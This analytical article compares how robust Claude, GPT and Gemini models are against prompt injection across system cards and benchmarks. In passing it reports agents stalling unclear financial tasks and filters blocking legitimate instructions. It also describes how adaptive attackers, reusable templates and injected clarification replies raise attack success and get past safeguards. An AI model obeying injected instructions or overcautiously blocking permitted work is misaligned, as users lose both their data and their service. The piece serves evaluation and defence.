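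How the attacks were developed may matter too. The browsing test runs in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product whose agent can use a browser, and Anthropic said in September that thinking cannot be disabled there. If the red-teamers developed their attacks in Cowork, they were attacking a model that was thinking, so their attacks might work best when thinking is on. Anthropic's statement also makes it unclear how it ran July's browsing test without thinking, though the large gap for Opus 4.8 suggests that the two settings did differ.

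### How safeguards erase the differences

Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, called auto mode, combines its probes with its classifier for tool calls. With auto mode and thinking on, the July browsing test produced these results:

| Model | Successes in 1,290 attempts, no safeguards | Successes with auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | About 12 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | About 48 | 0 |
| Mythos 5 | About 383 | 0 |
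| Opus 4.8 | About 406 | 1 |

The four models differ by a factor of more than 30 without safeguards, but with auto mode on, any remaining differences are too small for a test of this size to detect.

The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, but noted that it had no failures only with auto mode on. Two other models also had no failures, and auto mode reduced even Opus 4.8's failures from about 406 to one, so most of the improvement is due to the safeguards.

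Safeguards can also improve while the model stays the same. In May, VentureBeat reported from the Opus 4.8 system card that safeguards cut the success rate of browsing attacks from 31.5% to 0.5%. The July figure with auto mode was 0.08%. Because 0.5% and 0.08% correspond to only about six successful attacks and one, chance could explain part of the improvement between them.

The browser test that Anthropic published with Opus 4.5 compared attack success rates for the model alone, with the old safeguards and with the improved ones. The rates were 8.0%, 7.6% and 1.4% for Opus 4.5, and 13.8%, 10.7% and 2.0% for Sonnet 4, an older model. For a customer using Sonnet 4 with the old safeguards, adopting the new ones would therefore have lowered the rate much more than switching to Opus 4.5.

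Probes alone do less than auto mode. In July's computer-use test, they lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 only from 7.14% to 5.11%. In coding, probes reversed the order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Opus 5 was slightly more vulnerable without them, but with them the success rate was 0.18% against Opus 5 and 0.41% against Mythos 5.

Anthropic says that auto mode's two layers act independently, so an attack has to defeat both. But if the browsing attacks came from tests against Opus 4.7, the attackers may never have had a chance to study auto mode and design attacks that get past both layers. Many of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* also had attack success rates near zero until attackers adapted to them. A fairer test of auto mode would let attackers practise against the complete system.

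Anthropic's results also don't include the share of legitimate actions that auto mode blocks. A classifier that blocked every tool call would stop every attack but make the agent useless. A customer comparing two products would need this rate as well as the rate at which attacks succeed.

### A model's rate and a product's rate

The attack success rate without safeguards shows whether training has made the model itself more resistant to prompt injection. Developers who build agents directly on the model and have to supply the safeguards also need this rate. Someone who buys a finished product needs the rate with the product's safeguards on. In Cowork, for example, the probes always run, so no customer uses the version Anthropic tested without them.

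A product can also be more vulnerable than the model it is named after, because an older model may answer some of its requests. Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 but stricter safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. When one of its safeguard classifiers blocks a cybersecurity request, Opus 4.8 may answer instead.

In September's coding test with the earlier version of Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the valid requests sent to Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports that attacks succeeded 9.26% of the time overall but never in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The overall rate therefore almost entirely reflects Opus 4.8's performance. But the lack of successful attacks on Fable 5.1 doesn't prove that it would have resisted the others, because the classifier had removed the requests that looked most like cyberattacks.

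The same arrangement appears to have made Opus 5 look worse than it had in July. Its rate in the coding test rose from 0.56% to 2.68%, and Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests. Sonnet 5, which had no requests diverted to an older model, stayed at 0.3%. If Shade had become stronger between the two tests, Sonnet 5's rate would probably have risen too, so the diversions are the likelier explanation for Opus 5's increase.

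The next table shows how the September coding results varied with the attacker and the use of probes. Thinking was on throughout, and the rates include replies from older models.

| Model | Earlier Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
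| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |

The models rank in a different order in each column. Opus 5 is second against the earlier attacker, last against the stronger one and third when the probes are on. Fable 5.1 has the best result with probes, even though Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, including every one where an attack succeeded. Opus 5 and Fable 5 also failed on requests that they answered themselves.

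The probes cut Opus 5's attack success rate by 80% but Sonnet 5's by only 19%, and such uneven reductions can change the order of the models. This may be because only subtle attacks succeed against Sonnet 5, and subtle attacks are also harder for a probe to detect. The probes may also work better with some models than with others.

Anthropic describes the stronger Shade as a stress test, not a forecast of real attacks, because it practised on the same 40 scenarios and then had 200 attempts at each. That is a fair caution about the 90.93% figure, but the July coding test was permissive in the same ways and its result for Opus 5 was 0.56%, so the low July figure depended heavily on the strength of the attacker. Anthropic plans to make the stronger version its main coding test.

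Diverted requests also complicate comparisons between companies. A tester using a competitor's public endpoint may see no sign that a safeguard was triggered or that another model answered.

Hidden safeguards can make a model look either more or less robust than it is. Fable 5.1's safeguards against misuse sent requests to Opus 4.8, which was easier to attack, so an outside tester who didn't know about the switch would have blamed Fable 5.1 for Opus 4.8's failures. Anthropic now requires outside testers to keep the safeguard classifiers on, so they can measure the product with its safeguards more easily than the model alone.

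### Models released since August

The best figures for comparing Anthropic's models with GPT-6 Astra come from the enlarged Gray Swan benchmark. Gray Swan added about 670 attacks and nine scenarios, bringing the total to 37 scenarios. Anthropic published results on 1 September and OpenAI on 3 September.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Published by | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic | Misuse classifiers, but none against injection |
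| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic | Misuse classifiers, but none against injection |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | Anthropic | Misuse classifiers, but none against injection |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI | "Safeguards-enabled" version |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic | Public endpoint, safeguards unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI | Not specified |

The comparison of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra with 4.8% for Opus 5 combines figures from two companies' system cards. Both are estimates of the chance that at least one of 15 attack attempts succeeds, and both come from Gray Swan's competitions in the first and second quarters of 2026. Anthropic counts 1,804 attacks and OpenAI counts 1,810, so the two sets of attacks are almost certainly nearly the same.

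The safeguards are less well matched. OpenAI says Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, but doesn't specify which ones. The Claude models had no safeguards aimed at prompt injection. If Astra did, it had an advantage in the comparison. Opus 5 still has the lower rate.

Astra's 8.5% and the 2.0% that Anthropic reported for Opus 5 in July come from different versions of the benchmark. Comparing them would make Astra look more than four times as vulnerable as Opus 5, but the ratio is 1.8 when both are tested on the enlarged version. Opus 5's rate rose because the new version added nine scenarios to the original 28. If its rate on the original scenarios stayed at 2.0%, attackers must have succeeded about 14% of the time in the new ones.

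Fable 5.1 had the lowest published rate of the models in the table, at 1.0%, based on only five successful attacks in about 7,100 runs. An older model answered 23% of those runs, but this made little difference here. Opus 4.8 failed once in 1,653 runs on this benchmark, but Shade's attacks often succeeded against it in the coding test, possibly because Shade had trained against earlier Claude models.

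Anthropic also left out models that Gray Swan's participants had attacked in recent competitions, because the stored attacks would be biased against them. This removes one source of unfairness, but readers can't use the chart to compare those models with newer ones.

The benchmark also provides a check on OpenAI's training against GPT-Red. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the success rate of GPT-Red's indirect attacks fell by a factor of 18, while that of Gray Swan's human-written attacks fell by a factor of about three, from 27.0% to 8.5%. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because one is a rate per query and the other allows 15 attempts. Astra's safeguards may account for some of the fall in Gray Swan's test. Still, the result suggests that Astra is more robust than Sol against human-written attacks, but that GPT-Red's test exaggerates the improvement.

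Later Claude models have continued the trend, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that model, released on 22 September, as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. In the accompanying system card, Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test reported there, but also warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

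In October, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a similar improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5. Haiku 5.5 was the most robust of the models attacked in AutoPI's tests, so a cheap model is not necessarily easy to attack.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards, like the 5.1 pair. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviews their system card, which again covers prompt injection in agents. Fable 5.1's rates can't be assumed to apply to Fable 5.2, because both the model and the way it hands requests to older models may have changed.

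The table also has no rates for GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. It shows which of six models did best in September, so it can't show which model is the most robust in December 2026. Gray Swan's November competition included newer models, but it also collected jailbreaks and its models had guardrails, so its rates can't replace the missing ones.

### What the developers disclose

In February VentureBeat noted that Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 reported attack success rates by surface, number of attempts and safeguards. OpenAI's April system card for GPT-5.5 disclosed much less. VentureBeat pointed out that it covered prompt injection in a single section on known attacks against connectors.

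OpenAI has since disclosed more. In August it added average rates for direct and indirect attacks on the GPT-5.6 models, which TechRepublic reported, and in September it included Gray Swan's external test. The two companies' September system cards still differ in several ways.

| | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Surfaces | Separate results for coding, computer use and browsing | One average for coding, computer use and tool use in the external test |
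| Number of attempts | 1, 10 and 15 on stored attacks, 200 with Shade, 10 in browsing | 1, 10 and 15 on stored attacks, average per query with GPT-Red |
| Share of scenarios broken | Yes, on each of the three surfaces | No |
| Results with and without injection safeguards | Yes, on each of the three surfaces | No, external test with safeguards enabled |
| Direct injection | No | Yes |
| Other companies' models | Yes | No |

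OpenAI's card is more informative about direct injection, which Anthropic doesn't count as prompt injection. For indirect injection, Anthropic's card is more useful to a buyer. Its breakdown by surface also reveals weaknesses that an overall average could have hidden, such as the 29.7% for Mythos 5 in browsing and the 90.93% for Opus 5 against the stronger Shade. GPT-6 Astra may be just as uneven, but a single average across three surfaces can't show it.

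OpenAI reports the share of GPT-Red's attacks that the model resisted, while Anthropic reports the share of attacks that succeeded. On OpenAI's measure, resistance rises from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra, which looks like a small gain.

Only one indirect-injection measure appears in the same form in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's September cards, the success rate of Gray Swan's stored attacks after 1, 10 and 15 attempts. Google DeepMind has used a different measure for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share of scenarios in which all 150 attempts failed. Readers can't convert that share into a success rate after 15 attempts.

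## What "most robust" can mean

Even if every developer published the same kinds of figures, they would still have to decide which one defines "most robust". At least five definitions are reasonable, and they can rank different models first.

### Definitions based on success rates

Suppose a test has m scenarios, and that a single attempt succeeds with probability p₁ in the first, p₂ in the second and so on. The simplest definition is the **lowest average success rate**:

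average success rate = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ) ÷ m

This suits a buyer who mainly fears mass attacks, such as an instruction on a public web page that each agent reads once, but it counts every success equally. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a test of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with five goals for the attacker. They ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the rates for individual goals differed widely. Running a malicious script was easy and dangerous, while large-scale data theft rarely worked but would do great damage. CAISI therefore suggests looking at each goal separately as well as at the average.

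A company that expects a persistent attacker would do better to look for the **lowest k-attempt rate at a stated budget**. If attempts are independent, the k-attempt rate is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k over the scenarios, where pᵢ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds in scenario i. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each of its five goals, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The weakness of this measure is that the ranking can change with k, so the most robust model at one attempt may not be the most robust at a hundred.

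Researchers who study image classifiers met this problem years ago. They measure how often a classifier fails when an attacker can distort the image up to a fixed limit. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, compared four training methods meant to make classifiers robust. One had the lowest error rate of the four at the smallest distortion (38%) and the highest at the largest (92%). Risse et al. also found signs that some classifiers had learned to resist distortions only up to the limit used in training. A developer judged only on attackers' success within 15 attempts would have a similar incentive to do well at 15 and neglect other numbers of attempts.

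The third definition is the **fewest scenarios ever broken**, where a scenario counts as broken once a single attack succeeds. It helps a company decide which jobs to keep away from an agent, especially jobs where one successful attack would be unacceptable. But the count can only rise as people keep trying, so a new model has an unfair advantage over one that people have attacked for a year.

Whether Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5 is more robust depends on which of these definitions is used. In Anthropic's July tests of coding, computer use and browsing, with thinking on and no safeguards, attackers succeeded in 25 of 183 scenarios against Opus 5 and 20 against Sonnet 5. On Gray Swan's stored attacks, Opus 5 had the lower attack success rate at 15 attempts, 2.0% compared with 5.9% for Sonnet 5.

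### Highest cost to the first success

Success rates treat all attempts as equally expensive. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, give the example of two models that receive the same harmful request. One complies immediately and the other on the tenth try, yet both have a 100% success rate within ten attempts. Computer security has long used the "work factor", the effort an attacker must spend to break a system. Applied to prompt injection, the most robust model would be the one with the **highest cost to the first success**:

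cost to first success = the expected spending until one attempt works, using the cheapest known attack

This definition helps in judging whether an attack would be profitable. If breaking into an agent costs $5,000 and the attacker could steal only $500, a rational attacker will choose another target.

*TRACE* (2026), a paper on jailbreaking, estimates a related figure, the cost per success, by dividing the average budget used on each test case by the share of cases broken. In Anthropic's coding test, each of the 40 scenarios received 200 attempts, and 13 scenarios broke for Opus 5 and 7 for Sonnet 5. That is about 615 attempts per broken scenario for Opus 5 and 1,143 for Sonnet 5. An attacker who stopped working on each scenario after the first success would need fewer attempts.

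The computing power an attacker needs depends heavily on the method of attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much three jailbreaking methods needed to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. They compared Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a version that had received extra safety training. The figures are in trillions of arithmetic operations per request.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Ready-made templates |
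|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Never reached half | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B with safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

Safety training made the model harder to break with PAIR and templates but easier with GCG. An attacker who can choose among these methods will use templates, which take the least effort against both models, so the safety-trained model is more robust by this definition, but only by about 16%.

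Comparisons of attacker effort also depend on the unit of measurement. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that GCG needed 20 times as much computing power against a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters as against one with 0.5 billion. But each step of GCG runs the target model many times, and running a model 14 times as large takes about 14 times as much computing power. Most of the increase therefore comes from the target's size rather than greater resistance. Someone attacking a model over the internet pays for queries, so they would see a much smaller difference.

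Two other papers on jailbreaking factor attacker effort into the measure differently. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives less credit for successes that take more queries. But with the paper's settings, a success that uses the whole query budget still scores at least 0.8 out of 1, so the measure barely separates a model that fails on the first query from one that fails only on the last. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes using a small number of trials to predict how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate, such as 90%. Its predictions underestimate the success rate more often than they overestimate it, which would make a model seem to take more attempts to break than it does.

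Researchers also disagree about how much protection a defence provides by making attacks expensive. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, not to stop every attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* is stricter and would not consider a defence truly computationally secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors could beat it in a day. The protection depends heavily on whether attackers can reuse what they find. In the 2025 Arena, one template worked in 21 scenarios with small changes. Even if the first success with such a template takes a lot of effort, later ones take almost none.

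### Lowest expected loss in a given deployment

A buyer ultimately cares about the harm that attacks will do to its own business. By this definition, the most robust model is the one with the **lowest expected loss**:

expected loss = the sum, over all surfaces, of exposure × success probability × damage

Exposure is the number of attacks the agent will meet on a surface, and damage is the average cost of a successful one.

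Whether Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 is more robust depends on the deployment. With thinking on and no safeguards, the attack success rates per attempt for Opus 5 were 0.56% in coding, 0.54% in computer use, and 3.70% in browsing; for Sonnet 5 they were 0.31%, 2.25%, and 0.93%. If a company's agents meet equal numbers of attacks on the three surfaces and every success does the same damage, the overall rate is the average, 1.60% for Opus 5 and 1.16% for Sonnet 5. If 80% of the attacks come during computer use and 10% on each of the other surfaces, the rates are 0.86% and 1.92%. Opus 5 has the lower overall rate once computer use exceeds about 47% of attacks, with the rest split evenly.

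Safeguards and stronger attackers can change the order again. The third row below uses Anthropic's July rates, with probes on for coding and computer use and auto mode on for browsing. The last row uses the September coding rates for the stronger version of Shade. The Opus 5 rate in that row may include some replies from an older model.

| Deployment | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure, no safeguards | 1.60% | 1.16% |
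| 80% computer use, no safeguards | 0.86% | 1.92% |
| Equal exposure, with safeguards | 0.14% | 0.52% |
| 80% computer use, no safeguards, stronger attacker in coding | 9.9% | 3.8% |

Which model has the lower expected loss depends on the damage from each successful attack as well as on exposure. Suppose the company's agents run without safeguards and meet 100 attacks a year on each surface, and each successful attack costs $1,000. The expected loss is $4,800 with Opus 5 and $3,490 with Sonnet 5. If a successful attack in computer use costs $10,000 instead, because the agent can make payments there, the expected loss is $9,660 with Opus 5 and $23,740 with Sonnet 5.

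These sums only illustrate the method and can't show which model a real company should buy. Anthropic used a different attacker on each surface, and if one attacker was stronger than the others, its surface counts for too much in the total.

Few companies could fill in the formula accurately, because they don't know how many attacks they will face. Damage is also hard to price. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), a survey of older security measures, describes a method that uses weights to combine several kinds of harm into one "threat index", and warns that the result is hard to interpret. An expected loss also doesn't show how bad the worst case is. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $10,000, but only the $10 million loss could bankrupt a small company.

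### When one model dominates another

One model dominates another, and is clearly more robust, if it does at least as well against every attacker, at every budget and in every scenario tested, and better in at least one case. No way of weighting those test results can then rank it below the other model.

Dominance usually gives only a partial order, so some pairs of models have no ranking. Anthropic publishes averages and totals for each test, not results for each scenario, so outsiders can only check dominance test by test. Among the four Claude models in Anthropic's four July tests, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 both dominate Opus 4.8. The other four pairs are unranked because each model does better than the other on at least one test.

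Some of these pairs are unranked for trivial reasons. Sonnet 5 easily beat Opus 4.8 in three tests but did slightly worse on the stored attacks, with a rate of 5.9% against 5.5%, a difference of about a tenth of one scenario. A sensible tester would ignore differences that chance could easily produce. Sonnet 5 would then dominate Opus 4.8, and both Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 would dominate Mythos 5 because of its poor browsing result. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 would be tied, but such a tie may mean only that the test was too small. With 14 computer-use scenarios, even a large difference between two models could go unnoticed.

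Averaging each model's rank across the tests would force a complete ranking, but the result can depend on which other models are in the table. If only Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 are compared, each comes first in two tests and they tie. Adding Opus 4.8 leaves their scores unchanged but moves Opus 5 ahead, with an average rank of 1.5 to Sonnet 5's 1.75, because Opus 4.8 narrowly beats Sonnet 5 on the stored attacks.

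This happens often in other benchmarks. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, ranked language models on 57 academic subjects by accuracy, speed and length of output. In 44 of the subjects, they could reverse the order of two models by adding a third. Majority voting avoids that problem, but it can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. Gordienko and colleagues also show that voting gives a consistent ranking when the measures agree closely enough in certain ways, which testers can check before publishing one. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) discusses leaving some pairs unranked instead.

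Cryptographers have a similar problem, even though they can calculate attack effort much more precisely. They express security in bits, and each extra bit doubles the effort the best known attack requires. Gupta and Rana (2026), in *GAUGE*, compared ML-KEM-768, a standard designed to resist quantum computers, with the older cipher AES-192. Counting only computing time, ML-KEM-768 has 186 bits of security and AES-192 has 192. If memory counts as much as time, ML-KEM-768 has 318 bits and AES-192 still has 192. The order reverses once memory counts 4.5% as much as time. Gupta and Rana prove that when two schemes switch order like this, no single rating can reflect the real effort of attacks, rank every pair of schemes and remain independent of how the attacker's resources are weighted. They acknowledge that the general idea is old. The idea also applies to prompt injection, with attackers and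 surfaces in place of time and memory.

A stronger attacker can overturn dominance. Suppose Model A fails half as often as Model B in every test, and a new attacker then breaks A in 60% of scenarios and B in 20%. If the old results still count, neither model dominates the other, and the pair becomes unranked. If testers keep only the results from the strongest attacker, B ranks above A.

New attacks can greatly change a robustness result, as CAISI found when it tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The upgraded model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the best known attack succeeded only 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the benchmark's office tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on office tasks they had held back for testing. The new attacks also worked in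 banking, travel and messaging tasks, which the red-teamers had not used to develop them.

### Why usefulness belongs beside robustness

An agent that never reads its email is immune to attacks by email. In less extreme cases, a model or a safeguard can look robust because it does less work.

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, introduced three measures that many later studies use:

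| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Benign utility | The share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack |
| Utility under attack | The share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects |
| Targeted attack success rate | The share of attacked cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal |

Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weak models often tried to follow the planted instruction but failed. A low attack success rate can therefore result from a model's lack of ability.

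A safeguard can block attacks but also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a model for cybersecurity, tested an agent with and without guards on 32 AgentDojo tasks, using two fixed attacks on each. Without a guard, 16 of the 64 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 23 of the 32 tasks when there was no attack. One guard cut the successful attacks to 4 but also cut the completed tasks to 13. Another cut the successful attacks to 2 and the completed tasks only to 22. A simple pattern-matching filter stopped every attack, so it would rank first on attack success alone, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks with it, compared with 42 without a guard.

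Older benchmarks can also hide this loss of usefulness because they contain few helpful outside instructions, so a defence can do well by ignoring every outside instruction. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that an agent on a real shopping site may need to follow some, such as a request to log in before paying. They built 60 tasks that an agent can complete only by following some outside instructions. Two filters that look for injected text reduced the agent's usefulness almost to zero, because they couldn't tell helpful instructions from malicious ones.

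Hesitation can have the same effect as refusal. In tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo, *Render Before Reading* (2026) recorded no successful attacks with the default instructions, but the agent often put off financial tasks whose details were unclear. To test its resistance properly, the researchers first had to tell the agent that it had enough information to act.

Asking the user for details can open another route for an attack. Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *ASPI*, removed one necessary detail from each task so that the agent had to ask for it, then put the attacker's text in the reply. The attack success rate against OpenAI's o3 rose from 1.8% to 34.0%. This matters only where an attacker can tamper with the reply, but it shows that a model tested only on clear instructions may be much less robust when instructions are vague.

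Completing the user's task does not prove that an agent is safe either. *SIR* (2026) reports that three computer-use agents completed 94% to 98% of user tasks while under attack, and that most of the successful attacks left the user's task intact. Studies also define "utility under attack" differently. In *Learning to Inject* (2026), a case where the agent obeys the attacker and also finishes the user's task counts as a success, while AgentDojo would count it as a failure.

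A bank might want its agent to stop working as soon as it detects an attack, which would lower the agent's utility under attack. *ChatInject* (2025) argues that stopping already lowers the attack success rate, so utility and attack success should be reported together. Another approach is to test whether an agent can tell good requests from bad ones. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) measures how often agents complete a legitimate request after checking it through an independent channel. The models most vulnerable to attack completed at least 95% of legitimate requests, but in the Chinese version of the test they checked first in no more than 12.5% of cases.

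Anthropic's July injection results for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 don't include task completion. In a separate test in the same system card, Opus 5 helped with 99.8% of legitimate but sensitive cybersecurity requests, and Sonnet 5 helped with 91.6%. That test contained no injections, but it raises the possibility that Sonnet 5's slightly better injection result in coding partly reflects greater caution.

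### The case for a single ranking

Most buyers won't read a 190-page system card or estimate their exposure on three surfaces. They need a summary, and without an independent one they will probably rely on the developers' advertising. CAISI argues that comparative benchmarks help users understand the risks of the models they might adopt.

There is also evidence that robustness is partly a general trait. In the 2025 Arena, the Claude models did best and the GPT models also did well, both when people attacked them live and when Dziemian and colleagues replayed the successful attacks. Attacks that beat the most robust models usually beat the weaker ones too, while the reverse was rare. If this pattern held for all attacks, one ranking would be enough.

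But the two Arena results are not independent, because the replayed attacks came from the live competition. Models in the same family can also differ widely. In Anthropic's browsing test, attacks succeeded 34 times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Sonnet 5. That ratio is twice the one between the worst and best models in the live Arena, which included models from many companies. A buyer who knew only that Claude models were robust could have chosen one that failed in almost a third of browsing attacks.

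A ranking is therefore more useful for ruling out weak models than for choosing among the leaders. Testers could serve buyers better by grouping models into broad tiers for each surface, without ranking the models within a tier. Buyers could still quickly distinguish a model that fails 0.5% of the time from one that fails 8.5% of the time. Tiers would also prevent developers from advertising a lead that depends on one or two scenarios.

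### What a defensible claim must state

Official guidance is still incomplete. In January 2026, CAISI published a request in the Federal Register (2026) for information about securing AI agents. According to MeriTalk, CAISI was developing its own evaluation methods and guidelines and wanted to know how companies measure the security of their agents. CAISI had already recommended adapting attacks to the model, reporting results for each kind of harm and repeating attempts.

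A public red-teaming contest at the DEF CON hacking conference held attackers to a stricter standard than many developers apply to themselves. According to CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, participants had to show that an input was statistically likely to produce a bad output. The organisers had defined a flaw in advance as behaviour that significantly violated the model's published documentation. A company that calls its model "most robust" should likewise define failure before the test and show that its lead is larger than chance would explain.

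The table lists the least that such a claim should state, using Anthropic's July claim for Opus 5 as an example.

| What to state | Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking |
| Competitors and date | Named Claude, GPT and other models, July 2026 |
| Measure and budget | Chance of at least one success within 15 attempts, 2.0% |
| Attacker | Stored attacks that people wrote against earlier models |
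| Scenarios and harm | 28 scenarios in coding, computer use and tool use, all with irreversible harm |
| Safeguards | None added for Claude, unknown for other companies' models |
| Size of the lead | 0.6 percentage points over Mythos 5, or about a sixth of a scenario |
| Usefulness | No task completion rate |

If a developer trained its model against the attacker used in the test, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, a claim that the model is "most robust" should also include that fact.

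Anthropic could have written that Opus 5 and Mythos 5 had the lowest chance of failing within 15 stored attacks among the models it tested in July 2026. Their rates were 2.0% and 2.6% over 28 scenarios, with thinking on and no added safeguards. Anthropic could have added that the difference was too small to rank the two models, and that it had not measured how many of the users' tasks they completed.
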